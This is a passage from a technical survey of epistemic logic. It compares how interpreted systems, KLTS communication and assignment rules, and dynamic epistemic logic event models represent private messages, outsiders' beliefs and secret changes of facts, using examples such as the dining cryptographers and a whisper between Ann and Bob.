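The semicolon means "and then", and the plus sign means "or". What remains is to choose the public appearance of Ann's message. Suppose first that Cath sees Ann talking to Bob, so that both messages appear as "talk". Then suppose that both appear as τ. Leaving out the empty history, the agents see the following:

| History | Bob sees | Cath sees, with "talk" | Cath sees, with τ |
|---|---|---|---|
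| yes | draw | draw | draw |
| no | draw | draw | draw |
| yes, tell-yes | draw, tell-yes | draw, talk | draw |
| no, tell-no | draw, tell-no | draw, talk | draw |

Ann can distinguish all four histories. Bob can't distinguish the first two from each other, but he can distinguish each of the last two from every other history, so he knows p after "tell-yes". He also knows that Ann knew p, because she saw "yes" in the only history he considers possible.

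With "talk", Cath has two cells of two histories each, so she has eight links. After "yes, tell-yes", her links lead to that history and to "no, tell-no". In both histories Bob knows whether p is true, so Cath knows that he knows, but she doesn't know p herself.

With τ, all four histories look the same to Cath, so her indistinguishability relation has one cell and sixteen links. After the message, she considers it possible that Bob knows p, that he knows not-p, and that he knows neither. She is just as uncertain before the message, since she can't tell when Ann speaks. In the original example, it was common knowledge before the message that Bob didn't know whether p, but here Cath doesn't know this at any time after the draw.

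### Who paid for dinner?

David Chaum's dining cryptographers protocol, published in 1988, illustrates these definitions. In Dechesne and Mousavi's version, two cryptographers have dinner, and either one of them or their master pays. The master privately tells each cryptographer whether that cryptographer is paying. The cryptographers want an outside observer to learn whether one of them paid, but not which one.

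Each cryptographer tosses a coin and shows the other the result, written as 1 or 0. Each then counts the ones among the two coins and her own payment bit, which is 1 if she paid, and announces 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. The observer sees each step take place and hears the announcements, but doesn't see the coins or the payment bits. Here are three possible runs:

| Who paid | Coins | First announces | Second announces |
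|---|---|---|---|
| First cryptographer | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second cryptographer | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Master | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The observer has the same local state at the end of the first two runs, so she can't tell which cryptographer paid. This is true in general, because if we change any run in which the first cryptographer paid so that the second one paid and one coin landed the other way, exactly two of the three bits change for each cryptographer, and both announcements stay the same. The observer does know whether a cryptographer paid, since the announcements always differ if one did and are always equal if the master paid.

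She takes no part in the protocol and doesn't appear in the program. The designer only has to specify what each action looks like from outside. Dechesne and colleagues analyse a version with three cryptographers, in which the payer also remains anonymous to the other two.

### One appearance for all outsiders

An action has only one public appearance, which all outsiders share. Dechesne and Mousavi prove that, despite this limit, every finite system with at most two agents can be generated by some program if its local states start empty and grow by at most one observation per step. With three agents, there are systems that no program generates, because a single event may look different to each agent.

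The e-mail with a blind copy is such an event, because the open recipient and the people who receive nothing are both outsiders to the copy but see different things. Dechesne and Mousavi suggest letting ρ depend on the agent as well as the action.

This would make it possible to model the e-mail, but the open recipient would no longer be certain, as he was in the earlier event model, that nobody had received a blind copy. A message with a blind copy looks to him exactly like one without, so he considers both possible. The actual history is always among those an agent can't rule out, so an agent can never be certain of something false. Observations can leave an agent ignorant, but modelling deception requires some other source for the relation.

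### Local states that don't come from observations

Mardare (2007), in *Observing Distributed Computation*, uses the running program as the record of what an agent has observed. Each agent watches one process P, which may run alongside others. The agent can't distinguish P running alongside Q from P running alongside R, and it knows whatever is true in every state where P is running. Its indistinguishability relation is an equivalence relation on those states. Earlier actions affect what the agent can distinguish only if they affect what remains of P, so the agent has no separate memory.

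In *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled by Epistemic Process Calculus*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) give each agent i a function hᵢ from global states to "epistemic states". Agent i can't distinguish s from s′ if hᵢ(s) = hᵢ(s′), so indistinguishability is again an equivalence relation. The agents exchange messages containing data or knowledge, but no rule computes hᵢ from these messages. In the case study, Yu and colleagues list the values of hᵢ by hand.

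The case study has two drones, a ground control station and five global states. In s₁, both drones have received the command to attack and know it. One drone then attacks, which leads to s₂. According to the list, the other drone can't distinguish s₂ from the initial state s₀, where neither drone had received a command. It therefore no longer knows that it has received one, even though its next action is to attack. Ground control, which issued the command, can't distinguish them either.

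The definitions allow this, because equality of epistemic states gives S5 whatever the list contains. If the drone's local state were the sequence of messages it had received, that state would still include the command in s₂. When local states are derived from observations, every piece of knowledge can be traced to what the agent has observed. To find out why Bob knows p, one can look for the observation that rules out all the histories in which p is false.

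### Which histories product update can generate

Event models also produce histories, because after several product updates, each world is a starting world followed by a sequence of events. Drawing an arrow from each world to its successors gives an epistemic temporal model.

van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues (2009), in *Merging frameworks for interaction*, prove which epistemic temporal models arise in this way. If events don't change facts, the atoms must keep their truth values throughout each history. There are four further conditions. In what follows, h and g are histories, and he is the history h followed by the event e.

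**Synchronicity** means that if an agent can't distinguish two histories, they contain the same number of events. Product update ensures this because it links worlds only to others with equally many events. In the example of the unreliable network, an author who hears nothing can't tell a lost acceptance from a lost rejection, but he knows that the committee has sent one e-mail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes the usual convention, in which the clock ticks once for every event that changes the model. Synchronicity fails when Ann's message appears to Cath as τ, because Cath can't distinguish the history "yes" from the longer history "yes, tell-yes".

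**Perfect recall** means that once an agent can tell two histories apart, it can also tell their continuations apart. Formally, if an agent can't distinguish *he* from *gf*, it couldn't distinguish *h* from *g*. The product rule ensures this because it links two world-event pairs only if their worlds were already linked. The program that stores only the latest message violates perfect recall, because Bob can tell "p" from "not-p" but not "p, ping" from "not-p, ping".

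**No miracles.** If an agent can't distinguish history *h* from *g*, and somewhere can't distinguish a history ending in event *e* from one ending in *f*, then it can't distinguish *he* from *gf*. An agent can learn only from differences between events that it can observe. Cath can't distinguish the draws, and both of Ann's messages look to her like "talk", so by this condition she doesn't know *p* afterwards.

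Two histories are bisimilar if they agree on the facts and on what all agents know about the facts and about each other. Any event that can follow one must also be able to follow the other, because a precondition is a formula, and every formula has the same truth value in bisimilar histories. Suppose Ann can phone Bob after h but not after g, because her battery is dead in g. If no atom mentions the battery and the histories are otherwise alike, no precondition can express the difference. Adding the atom "the phone works" solves the problem.

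These conditions are also sufficient if there are finitely many histories of each length, because one can reconstruct the event model for each step:

1. Its events are those that occur at that step of the tree.
2. Each event's precondition is a formula that is true after exactly the histories that the event can follow. The fourth condition guarantees that there is one.
3. Agent i has a link from e to f if it has a link from he to gf for some histories h and g.

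If the tree links he to gf, then it links h to g by perfect recall, and the event model links e to f by step 3. The product therefore links he to gf too. Conversely, if the tree links h to g and the event model links e to f, then the tree links he to gf because there are no miracles. So the product has the same links as the tree.

The axiom for knowledge after an event contains two of these conditions. The first is perfect recall, which means that if an agent already knows φ will be true after every event it can't distinguish from e, then it knows φ after e. The second is the converse, no miracles, which means that if the agent knows φ after e, then it already knew φ would be true after each of those events.

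### Forgetting and not noticing

*Some Notes on Temporal Justification Logic* (2015) gives separate axioms for systems with perfect recall and for those that are also synchronous. The axiom for synchronous systems with perfect recall is Kᵢ○φ → ○Kᵢφ, where ○ means "at the next moment". If an agent knows that φ will be true at the next moment, then at that moment it knows φ. This can fail in a system that isn't synchronous, even if the agent remembers everything it has seen.

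Cath violates this when Ann's message appears to her as τ. Before the draw, she knows that at the next moment Ann will not yet have told Bob anything, because the draw comes first. After the draw, she no longer knows that Ann hasn't told Bob, since Ann may already have spoken. Cath remembers everything she has observed, but she can't tell how much time has passed. As Dechesne and Mousavi note, an action that appears to an outsider as τ breaks both synchronicity and this form of perfect recall.

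They leave open when their systems satisfy "no miracles", but their definitions imply that the systems do so if no action hidden from an agent appears as τ. Every event then adds exactly one observation to the end of each agent's local state. If an agent has the same sequence of observations after history h followed by event e as after history g followed by event f, the last observations are equal, so e and f look the same to that agent. An action's appearance never changes, so e and f also look the same after any other history. Whenever two histories give the agent equal sequences, adding e to one and f to the other therefore keeps the sequences equal.

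Cryptography doesn't fit this pattern. Suppose Bob receives an encrypted bit and can't distinguish the history in which it is 0 from the one in which it is 1, because the ciphertexts look the same to him. He then receives the key, which is the same in both histories, yet afterwards he knows the bit. Dechesne and colleagues acknowledge that keys let agents distinguish more histories and that their framework would need to be extended to handle this. For a single encrypted bit, a designer can replace the arrival of the key with two events that Bob can tell apart, "the key reveals 0" and "the key reveals 1". This avoids the miracle, but the designer has to work out what the key reveals instead of deriving it from the model.

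*Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions* (2014) represents time by adding a relation between earlier and later worlds to Kripke models, and it allows event models to contain past states. Whether the updated model has properties such as synchronicity then depends on the update. For instance, updating a synchronous model with a synchronous event model that preserves the past produces another synchronous model. Event models as ordinarily used, without this relation, cover only systems that have all of these properties.

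### The cost of keeping a history

van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Ruan had a practical reason for connecting the two approaches. Most programs that check formulas about knowledge and time work on interpreted systems, and the only checker they knew of that was based on dynamic epistemic logic was DEMO. Given a model, an actual world and a formula with events, they construct an interpreted system in which a translation of the formula has the same truth value. The formula itself determines which sequences of events the system needs to contain. They report that DEMO took 1,864 seconds to check a well-known riddle about a sum and a product, while a checker for interpreted systems took 90 seconds on the same computer. The faster program also stored sets of states in a compressed form, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the semantics.

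Histories take up space because they never repeat. If k events are possible at every step, there are kⁿ histories of length n. A KLTS with finitely many atoms and program configurations has finitely many states, since there are only finitely many relations between its worlds. The database server and the web application can therefore exchange queries forever and keep returning to earlier states, whereas with histories every round leads to new states. Dechesne and Mousavi's process algebra has no recursion, so every program in it eventually stops.

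Interpreted systems allow shorter records, but an agent with a shorter record may know less. Suppose Ann sends Bob the message p any number of times, and his local state is "p" however often he has received it. He needs only two local states, one before the first message and one after it, and he never forgets p. But he can't tell one message from ten, so the system isn't synchronous. If Ann and Bob have agreed that a third message means "come home", he has to count the messages to know when she has told him to.

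## What outsiders know about a private message

Suppose Cath knows that Bob doesn't know whether p, and then Ann whispers p to Bob, so that he now knows. If Cath's accessibility relation is still reflexive, everything she knows is true, so she can't still know that Bob is ignorant. She either learns that he knows, becomes unsure, or goes on believing, wrongly, that he doesn't know. In the last case, her relation is no longer reflexive, so it is no longer an equivalence relation.

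A message's content can therefore stay hidden from Cath while every relation remains an equivalence relation. But if she knew beforehand that Bob didn't know the content, the message must change some of what she knows.

### Three event models for one whisper

Suppose first that Cath watches Ann answer Bob's question but can't hear the answer. This is a semi-private announcement. The event model has two events: "Ann tells Bob p", with the precondition p, and "Ann tells Bob not-p", with the precondition not-p. Ann and Bob can tell the two events apart, but Cath can't. Only one event can occur in each of the two original worlds, so the product also has two worlds, which we still call {p} and ∅.

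In a fully private announcement, Cath is certain that Ann said nothing. The two events are now "Ann tells Bob p", with the precondition p, and "nothing happens", which can occur anywhere. Cath's only link from either event leads to "nothing happens". The product has three worlds:

- t, where p is true and Ann has told Bob (the actual world),
- u, where p is true and nothing has happened,
- v, where p is false and nothing has happened.

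A suspected announcement has the same events and preconditions, but Cath can't tell the two events apart, whichever of them occurs. The product has the same three worlds with different links for Cath:

| | Semi-private | Fully private | Suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | {p}, ∅ | t, u, v | t, u, v |
| Ann's links | each world to itself | each world to itself | each world to itself |
| Bob's links | each world to itself | t to itself; u and v to themselves and each other | t to itself; u and v to themselves and each other |
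| Cath's links | all four | t to u and v; u and v to themselves and each other | all nine |
| Does Bob know whether p, according to Cath? | She knows that he does | She wrongly believes that he doesn't | She doesn't know |

In all three cases, Bob knows p and Cath doesn't. After the semi-private announcement, Cath considers {p} and ∅ possible, and she knows that Bob knows whether p because he does in both. After the fully private one, her links from t lead only to u and v, where Bob doesn't know whether p, so she believes that he doesn't know. Her relation still satisfies KD45, but it isn't reflexive, because t has no link to itself, or symmetric, because u and v have no links back to t.

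After the suspected announcement, Cath's relation is an equivalence relation with a single cell. Bob knows p in t but not in u, so she no longer knows that he is ignorant. But she now knows that if Bob knows whether p, then p is true, because p is the only message she suspects. If she thinks Ann might instead have told him not-p, the event model needs a third event and the product has four worlds, all in one cell for Cath. These match the four histories in the earlier observation-based example where Ann's message appeared to Cath as τ. The version where both messages appeared as "talk" matches the semi-private announcement.

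Outsiders can differ in what they believe about a private message. *Exploring the KD45n Property of a Kripke Model* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2015) describes an event model with three events: the message p, the message not-p, and nothing. If Cath watches while a fourth friend, Dan, is out of the room, Cath's links join the two messages and all of Dan's lead to "nothing". Cath then knows that Bob knows whether p, and Dan is certain that Bob doesn't.

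The people who share the secret can be wrong too. In a scenario from Baltag and colleagues, the outsider only pretends to be asleep and thinks she hears whispering, while the whisperers are sure that she suspects nothing. Modeling this takes four events, because "message" and "no message" can each occur with a suspicious outsider or an oblivious one. Applying this model to Ann's whisper gives six worlds. Cath has a link from the actual world to itself, but Ann and Bob don't, because they wrongly believe that Cath is certain nothing happened.

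### Communication in a KLTS is semi-private

The rule for communication in a KLTS always has the effect of a semi-private announcement. For any message ψ, the corresponding event model has two events, with preconditions ψ and not-ψ, that only the receivers can tell apart.

1. Every world satisfies exactly one of the preconditions, so the product has one world for each old world, with the same true atoms.
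2. A receiver keeps a link if and only if the same event occurs at both ends, which means that the two worlds agree on ψ.
3. Everyone else keeps all their links.

These are exactly the changes that the KLTS rule makes. The rule corresponds to a special case of the definition in de Haan and van de Pol, which allows any two statements in place of ψ and not-ψ. Under that definition, outsiders learn that at least one of the two statements is true. For ψ and not-ψ this tells them nothing, because one of the two is always true.

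The sender counts as an outsider in this event model because the KLTS rule doesn't change her links. Treating her as an outsider makes no difference in Ann's case, since Ann can already tell {p} from ∅, but it matters if the sender doesn't know whether ψ in some other world. In the earlier example where Ann knew whether p only if q was true, Bob learned p from her without learning that she knew it.

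Aldini and Fusco write that the transfer of knowledge "involves only the agents in J and no one else", where J is the set of receivers. This is true of the relations but not of the knowledge. A state has only one relation for Bob, and the logic uses it whenever it evaluates a statement about him, including at worlds that only Cath considers possible. In the state before the whisper, this formula is true:

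> ⌜K_Cath ¬(K_Bob p ∨ K_Bob ¬p)⌝

In the state after it, this one is true:

> ⌜K_Cath (K_Bob p ∨ K_Bob ¬p)⌝

Cath has the same four links in both states, but her knowledge has changed. Bob no longer has a link between {p} and ∅, so he knows whether p at both of the worlds Cath considers possible, and she therefore knows that he knows whether p. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so it is common knowledge that Bob knows whether p.

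Cath can act on this. Suppose her program contains the guarded action [K_Bob p ∨ K_Bob ¬p]alarm, which she can perform only if she knows that Bob knows whether p. She can't perform it before the whisper but can immediately afterwards, although only a silent step has occurred. Ann could therefore signal to Cath by whispering to Bob.

The published Cluedo model has a leak of this kind. When a player secretly shows the asker a card, Aldini and Fusco have him send the third player a separate message, "I have at least one of these two cards", which is all she should learn. But if he shows card 5, for example, the asker also comes to know whether he holds card 5. In the first exchange of the game, the third player then knows that the asker knows whether he holds card 5, but not whether he holds the other card the asker named. So the third player can tell which card he showed.

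A person would infer that the player holds card 5, since players show only cards they have. The third player in the model doesn't infer this, because her own links haven't changed. The same happens if Ann's program can send p but has no instruction for sending not-p. Anyone who knew the program and noticed the message could infer p. Cath in effect notices the message, because she learns that Bob knows whether p, but she doesn't infer p. Under the KLTS rule, she reasons as if Ann would have told Bob not-p had p been false.

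Aldini and Fusco say that an event model can simulate their communication, but only "artificially", as two announcements that agents can access differently. But the second announcement represents what Cath thinks might have happened instead. If p were the only event, the result would be a public announcement. The KLTS rule implicitly includes the second announcement too, because it gives Bob knowledge of not-p in ∅.

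### A suspected message in a KLTS

A KLTS can represent a suspected announcement with an extra atom. With p as the only atom it can't, because u and t have the same true atoms and each set of atoms occurs only once. So let m mean "Ann has told Bob", and suppose that m is false at first and everyone knows this. Ann makes m true in secret, which leaves Bob and Cath unable to distinguish any of the four worlds. She then sends Bob the message "m and p", which gives these cells:

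| Agent | Cells |
|---|---|
| Ann | four cells of one world each |
| Bob | {{m, p}}, {{m}, {p}, ∅} |
| Cath | one cell of four worlds |

In the actual world {m, p}, Bob knows p. Cath also considers {p} possible, where Bob doesn't know p, so she can neither tell whether he knows it nor perform the alarm action. For statements that don't mention m, this model is equivalent to the three-world model of the suspected announcement.

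The disguise is imperfect, because a program with guards about the compound statement "m and p" could detect both the assignment and the message. At the start, Cath knows that Bob knows whether "m and p" is true, because he knows that m is false. After the assignment, she knows that he no longer knows whether it is true, and after the message, she knows that he does again.

No extra atom can produce a fully private announcement in a KLTS, because a reflexive relation can't represent Cath's false belief. Aldini and Fusco say that adding false beliefs would require a belief operator and a way to handle contradictions.

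### When an outsider finds out

Those contradictions arise easily. Suppose that after whispering to Bob, Ann says aloud, "Bob knows p." Her announcement deletes every world in which Bob doesn't know p.

- **After the semi-private announcement**, only {p} remains, so Cath learns p.
- **After the suspected announcement**, only t remains. Cath learns p and also learns that Ann had whispered.
- **After the fully private announcement**, only t remains as well, but all of Cath's links from t led to u and v. She has no links left, so her beliefs are inconsistent.

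The announcement is true, and both the model and the event model satisfy KD45, but the updated model doesn't. It violates seriality, which requires every world to have a link to at least one world. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) points out that product update therefore doesn't preserve KD45, although it does preserve S5.

Aucher (2008), in *Perspectives on Belief and Change*, gives the same example with a coin, and works out exactly when seriality survives. Assume that the event model is serial and at least one event can occur. Then the product is serial if and only if this condition holds for every world w, every event e that can occur in w, and every agent i:

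Agent i has a link from w to some world v and a link from e to some event f that can occur in v.

Each agent must consider possible at least one event that could have happened in a world she considers possible. Ann's announcement doesn't meet this condition in t, because the only event is "Ann says that Bob knows p", which can't occur in u or v.

The condition covers the whole product, but what agents believe at the actual world depends only on the part they can reach from it. Aucher therefore gives a second test, a formula that checks seriality step by step outwards from the actual world. If the model has m worlds and the event model has k events, checking to a depth of m × k is always enough.

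Some announcements, such as "p is true, and Cath believes that it is false", fail in every KD45 model. If this announcement is true, p is false in every world Cath considers possible. The announcement is therefore false in all those worlds, and making it publicly deletes them.

### Keeping beliefs consistent

One way to avoid the problem is to restrict the models and messages in advance. Son and colleagues call a model semi-reflexive if each agent has a link from every world to some world with the same true atoms, though the agents' beliefs may differ there. Agents can therefore be wrong about each other but never certain of a false claim about the facts. In the fully private case, Cath's link from t to u satisfies this condition because p is true in both worlds.

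Son and colleagues define a class of "primitive" event models. These must satisfy KD45, and their preconditions can't mention anyone's beliefs. Also, if an agent has a link from one event to a different one, then either the first event must have a link to itself for that agent, or the second must be able to occur in any world and neither event can change any facts. They prove that updating a semi-reflexive KD45 model with a primitive event model gives another semi-reflexive KD45 model, so any sequence of such updates preserves these properties.

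Public, semi-private and fully private announcements of an atom are all primitive, so Ann can whisper about atoms as often as she likes without making anyone's beliefs inconsistent. The restriction works by excluding messages about what an agent knows, such as "Bob knows p", because that is the kind of message that would reveal the secret.

Son and colleagues also define knowledge as true belief, so that one relation represents both. After the fully private whisper, Cath falsely believes in t that Bob is ignorant, so she doesn't know it. In u and v her belief is true and counts as knowledge, so in t she believes she knows that Bob is ignorant. She therefore doesn't know that she doesn't know it, and negative introspection fails for knowledge, though it still holds for belief.

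Action languages let designers specify such updates without drawing event models by hand. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015) presents *mA+*, in which a designer states who observes an action and under what conditions. Full observers of an announcement learn its content. Partial observers learn only that the full observers have learned it, as in a semi-private announcement. Everyone else is oblivious, as in a fully private announcement. The language has no category for an outsider who merely suspects something.

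Whether an agent is oblivious can depend on earlier actions. In the main example, agent A wants to look at a coin in a box and wants B, but not C, to know she has looked. She distracts C, signals to B to watch, opens the box and looks inside. If C were still watching, he would be a partial observer. For actions that C misses, the new model includes a copy of the old one, and all of C's links from the new worlds lead into this copy. He therefore keeps his old beliefs, including the false belief that nobody knows which way up the coin is.

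Baral and colleagues assume that announcements are true and that hearers always believe them. They leave out cases where an agent discovers a mistake by looking or by hearing an announcement. This simplifies the language, but a designer can't use the language to work out what happens when C is told the truth.

Other approaches let an agent meet information that contradicts her beliefs. Deciding what she should believe next is hard, because logic alone doesn't determine which of her old beliefs she should give up. Each proposal makes that choice differently:

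- **Ignoring the message.** *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* describes sceptical agents, who don't accept information that contradicts what they already believe. Cath's beliefs stay consistent, but when Ann truthfully says that Bob knows p, she goes on believing that he doesn't.
- **Starting again from another model.** In *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (2023), an agent whose beliefs have become inconsistent replaces her part of the model and applies the announcement again. If Cath replaced hers with the model of a suspected whisper, the announcement would then teach her p. She needs such an alternative to fall back on.
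- **Reopening a possibility.** *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) adds a second relation to event models, and uses it to represent Bob telling Alice that p *might* be true. Ordinary product update guarantees perfect recall, so it can't make an agent consider possible something she had ruled out.

Product update applies to a single model that all agents share, so a change meant for one agent can leak into what others believe about him. To address this, Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2026), in *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs*, split the model into separate clusters, one for each agent's view, with further clusters for that agent's view of the others. Bob's beliefs can then change in one cluster without changing in Cath's, so she still believes that he is ignorant.

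Their procedure takes a goal, such as "Bob believes p and Ann believes that Bob believes p", and constructs an event model that achieves it. It keeps beliefs consistent where possible and changes unrelated beliefs as little as it can. After each update it keeps only the worlds reachable from the actual one, so the first update makes the model grow at most in proportion to the length of the goal. A goal can use only "and" to combine statements about what agents believe. The procedure can't yet make an agent unsure of something, so it can't produce a suspected announcement.

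### Choosing an assumption about outsiders

The KLTS rule assumes that outsiders always find out who received a message and which question it answered. This assumption is reasonable if the question was public and the sender had to answer it whatever the answer was. For example, a referee might tell one player the result of a coin toss while the others watch, or a server might have to return an encrypted yes or no at a fixed step of a protocol. The assumption isn't reasonable if the existence of the message is secret, or if the sender would have said nothing had the answer been different.

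In an observation-based model, outsiders know the protocol and draw every conclusion that their observations allow. A message they can see is semi-private if Ann would have answered either way, and they can at most suspect a message they can't see. The model is suited to analyzing eavesdroppers, who usually know the protocol, but it can't represent someone who has never considered that the others might be talking.

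Event models don't fix what outsiders know about a message, so the designer has to state what each outsider considers possible. Treating an announcement as fully private is reasonable when outsiders have no reason to suspect a message, such as people left off an e-mail, as long as they don't later learn of it in a way that contradicts their beliefs. The same assumption is risky in a security analysis. Suppose Ann whispers to Bob only when p is true. If the model treats Cath as unaware of the whisper, she learns nothing and p appears to stay secret. But if Cath knows Ann's habit and sees her whispering, she learns p even though she can't hear the message.

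## How agents lose knowledge when facts change out of sight

Cath can stop knowing that Bob is ignorant merely by suspecting that Ann has whispered to him. Three other changes can also end an agent's knowledge, and it is easy to run them together:

- Ann secretly makes p false. Cath knew that p was true, and now she doesn't know whether it is.
- Ann tells Bob, "p is true and you don't know it." Ann knew this before she spoke. Afterwards it is false, so she can't know it.
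- Bob's program overwrites the message p with a later one. The fact hasn't changed, but Bob no longer knows it.

The three cases differ in what the agent still knows about the past. Cath still knows that p was true before Ann acted, and Ann still knows that her sentence was true when she began it. Bob can no longer tell whether he received p or not-p, so only he has forgotten something.

### What the assignment rule gets right

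When an agent sets p in a KLTS, it loses its links between worlds that differ on p, and every other agent gains links between worlds that differ only on p. This update always ends with a full transitive closure. The other agents can therefore lose knowledge, which Aldini and Fusco count as an advantage over updates that can only delete links.

To judge the rule, we need an independent idea of what each agent should know afterwards. We can get one by taking the worlds the agent considered possible just before the change and working out what each could have become, as far as the agent can tell. If Ann has set p to true, p should become true in each of her worlds and the other atoms should stay the same. Cath, who noticed nothing but can't exclude a change, should keep each of her worlds and add the world that differs from it only on p.

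The rule gives the same result when an agent knows only the values of some set K of atoms. For an outsider, adding the twins removes only its knowledge of the value of p, and the rule does the same, as shown earlier. For the agent that sets p, carrying its worlds along gives every world that has the new value of p and agrees with the old actual world on the rest of K. The rule leaves the agent with exactly these worlds.

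### Cath loses an atom nobody touched

In the next example, Cath learns how two atoms are related. The actual world is {p}, Ann can tell all four worlds apart, and Cath can tell none of them apart. Ann tells Cath that exactly one of p and q is true, and then tells her "p and not q". Cath now knows both values. If Ann's second message is just "p", Cath learns the same thing, because she already knows that exactly one atom is true.

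Ann then secretly makes p false, and the actual world becomes ∅.

| | Second message "p and not q" | Second message "p" |
|---|---|---|
| Cath's cells before the change | {{p}}, {{q}}, {∅, {p, q}} | four cells of one world each |
| What she knows before it | p is true, q is false | p is true, q is false |
| Her cells after the change | one cell of four worlds | {∅, {p}}, {{q}, {p, q}} |
| What she knows after it | neither value | q is false |

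In both cases, Cath should no longer know that p is true, but she should still know that q is false. Her only possible world was {p}, so she should now consider {p} and ∅ possible, and q is false in both. After the message "p and not q", the rule also makes her lose her knowledge that q is false, even though nobody changed q.

If Ann and Cath are the only agents, no formula about their knowledge distinguishes the two cases before the change, because neither has a link from {p} to any other world. The rule still gives different results, because it depends on links that don't affect anything the agents currently know.

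This could affect the call for proposals, where the client knows r₂ and knows that r₂ and p₂ together make the second offer acceptable (acc₂). Suppose the client learned this implication from a message, and the provider then sends p₂, so the client infers acc₂. If the provider secretly sets p₂ to false before the client decides, the client should stop knowing p₂ but still know acc₂, which is a separate atom that nobody has changed. Under the rule, the client loses both and rejects the offer.

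### Ann learns an atom she never looked at

Under the rule, the agent that makes the change can also gain knowledge. Suppose both atoms are false. Bob has told Ann that they have the same value, and she knows nothing else about them. Her cells are {∅, {p, q}} and {{p}, {q}}. She makes p true.

She should now consider two worlds possible. If both atoms were false, the world is now {p}. If both were true, her assignment changed nothing and the world is still {p, q}. She therefore knows that p is true but cannot tell whether q is.

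The assignment rule removes Ann's links between worlds that differ on p, which splits both of her cells. The new actual world {p} is alone in its cell, so Ann knows that q is false. Under this rule, a robot that knew only that two switches were in the same position could learn the position of one by turning on the other.

The problem remains even if her assignment changes no facts. If she sets p to false when it is already false, the actual world ∅ is alone in its cell, and she again knows that q is false. In effect, the rule lets her learn the old value of p as she overwrites it.

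An agent can also lose knowledge through its own assignment. Suppose the actual world is {p} and Bob tells Ann first "p" and then "p and not q". Her cells are {{p}}, {{p, q}} and {∅, {q}}, so she knows that q is false. When she makes p false, the actual world becomes ∅, which shares a cell with {q}, so she no longer knows whether q is true.

### Reading the old relation in the wrong place

All these errors have the same cause. For each world, an agent's relation gives the worlds the agent would consider possible *if that world were the actual one*. When Ann makes p false, the actual world changes from {p} to ∅, so the rule evaluates Cath's knowledge at ∅. But the links from ∅ describe what Cath would have known if both atoms had been false when Ann's messages arrived. In that case she could not have told ∅ from {p, q}. In fact p was true then, so the links from {p} describe what she actually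 learned.

When an agent knows the values of a set of atoms, its links follow the same pattern from every world, so it doesn't matter that the rule takes them from the wrong world.

The closure can leave outsiders knowing too little about the facts, but never too much. The new actual world is linked to the old one, which is linked to every world the outsider considered possible, and each of those is linked to its twin. The closure therefore includes every world it should, and it may include others. (The published closure can miss some of the twins, because they may be three steps away.) The closure includes no extra worlds, whichever world is actual, exactly when the outsider's relation commutes with the relation "differs at most on p". This is the same condition that makes a two-step path sufficient for every connection.

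This condition does not protect the agent that makes the change. The relation that let Ann learn q commutes with "differs at most on p", so neither the condition nor a better closure would have prevented the mistake. A designer who uses secret assignments in a KLTS should therefore send only the values of atoms, or check by hand every agent that has received a compound message.

### Events that change facts

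In an event model, one can carry the old relation along with the change. Each event gets a postcondition as well as a precondition. For each atom p, the postcondition is a formula, and p is true after the event if and only if that formula was true before it. van Ditmarsch and Kooi, in *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, use a definition due to van Eijck and study what such events can do. The rules for worlds and links in the product stay the same. Only the rule for atoms changes, and so does the corresponding axiom:

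> [e]p ↔ (pre(e) → post(e)(p))

For Cath, two events are enough. "p becomes false" can occur anywhere and makes p false, while "nothing happens" can also occur anywhere and leaves every atom as it was. Ann can tell these events apart and Cath can't. The product has eight worlds, and the table gives the atoms true in each:

| Old world | After "p becomes false" | After "nothing happens" |
|---|---|---|
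| {p} | ∅ (actual) | {p} |
| {q} | {q} | {q} |
| ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| {p, q} | {q} | {p, q} |

After the message "p and not q", Cath's cells were {{p}}, {{q}} and {∅, {p, q}}. The two worlds in the first row of the table now form one cell, and q is false in both, so she no longer knows whether p is true but still knows that q is false. If Ann's second message was "p", the worlds from ∅ and {p, q} are also in separate cells, but the first row is the same. Cath knows the same things in both cases, as she should.

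The axioms give the same answer without a table. Write f for "p becomes false", s for "nothing happens" and C for Cath. Since she can't tell f from s,

> [f]K_C ¬q ↔ (K_C[f]¬q ∧ K_C[s]¬q) ↔ K_C ¬q

Neither event affects q, so Cath knows that q is false afterwards if and only if she knew it before.

The drawback is that several worlds have the same valuation. Three of the eight worlds have no true atoms. In the one that came from {p}, Cath knows that q is false, but in the two that came from ∅ she doesn't. A KLTS can have only one world with no true atoms. If we merge all the worlds in the table that have the same true atoms and then take the transitive closure, Cath's three cells become one cell of four worlds, as they do under the assignment rule. Applying this event model and then merging in this way gives the same result as the assignment rule for any starting relation. The column for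 "nothing happens" contains the agent's old links, and the links within each row join worlds that differ at most on p. A path of these two kinds of link can replace any other link in the product, so the others add nothing to the closure.

If Ann and Cath are the only agents, six of the eight worlds are unreachable from the actual one, and a KLTS with a better rule could represent the other two. But if Bob is also an agent and can distinguish neither the old worlds nor the events, he considers all eight worlds possible. Merging bisimilar worlds still leaves six, including two copies of ∅ and two of {q}. A KLTS could represent these six only with an extra atom for the old value of p, much like the copies of atoms in Gattinger's encodings.

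Ann initially knows only that p and q have the same value, so her cell is {∅, {p, q}}. When she makes p true, she can tell the event "p becomes true" from "nothing happens". The event turns ∅ into {p} and leaves {p, q} unchanged, so she now considers {p} and {p, q} possible and knows p but not q. The product again contains duplicates, with three worlds in which only p is true.

### What outsiders suspect about a change

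Postconditions let a designer choose which changes an outsider considers possible. Under the assignment rule, outsiders always consider it possible that p received either value. If Cath already knows that p is false and Ann sets it to false again, Cath loses this knowledge. If a designer uses postconditions and includes only the events "p becomes false" and "nothing happens", Cath keeps it, because neither event could have made p true. Adding a third event, "p becomes true", reproduces the KLTS assumption.

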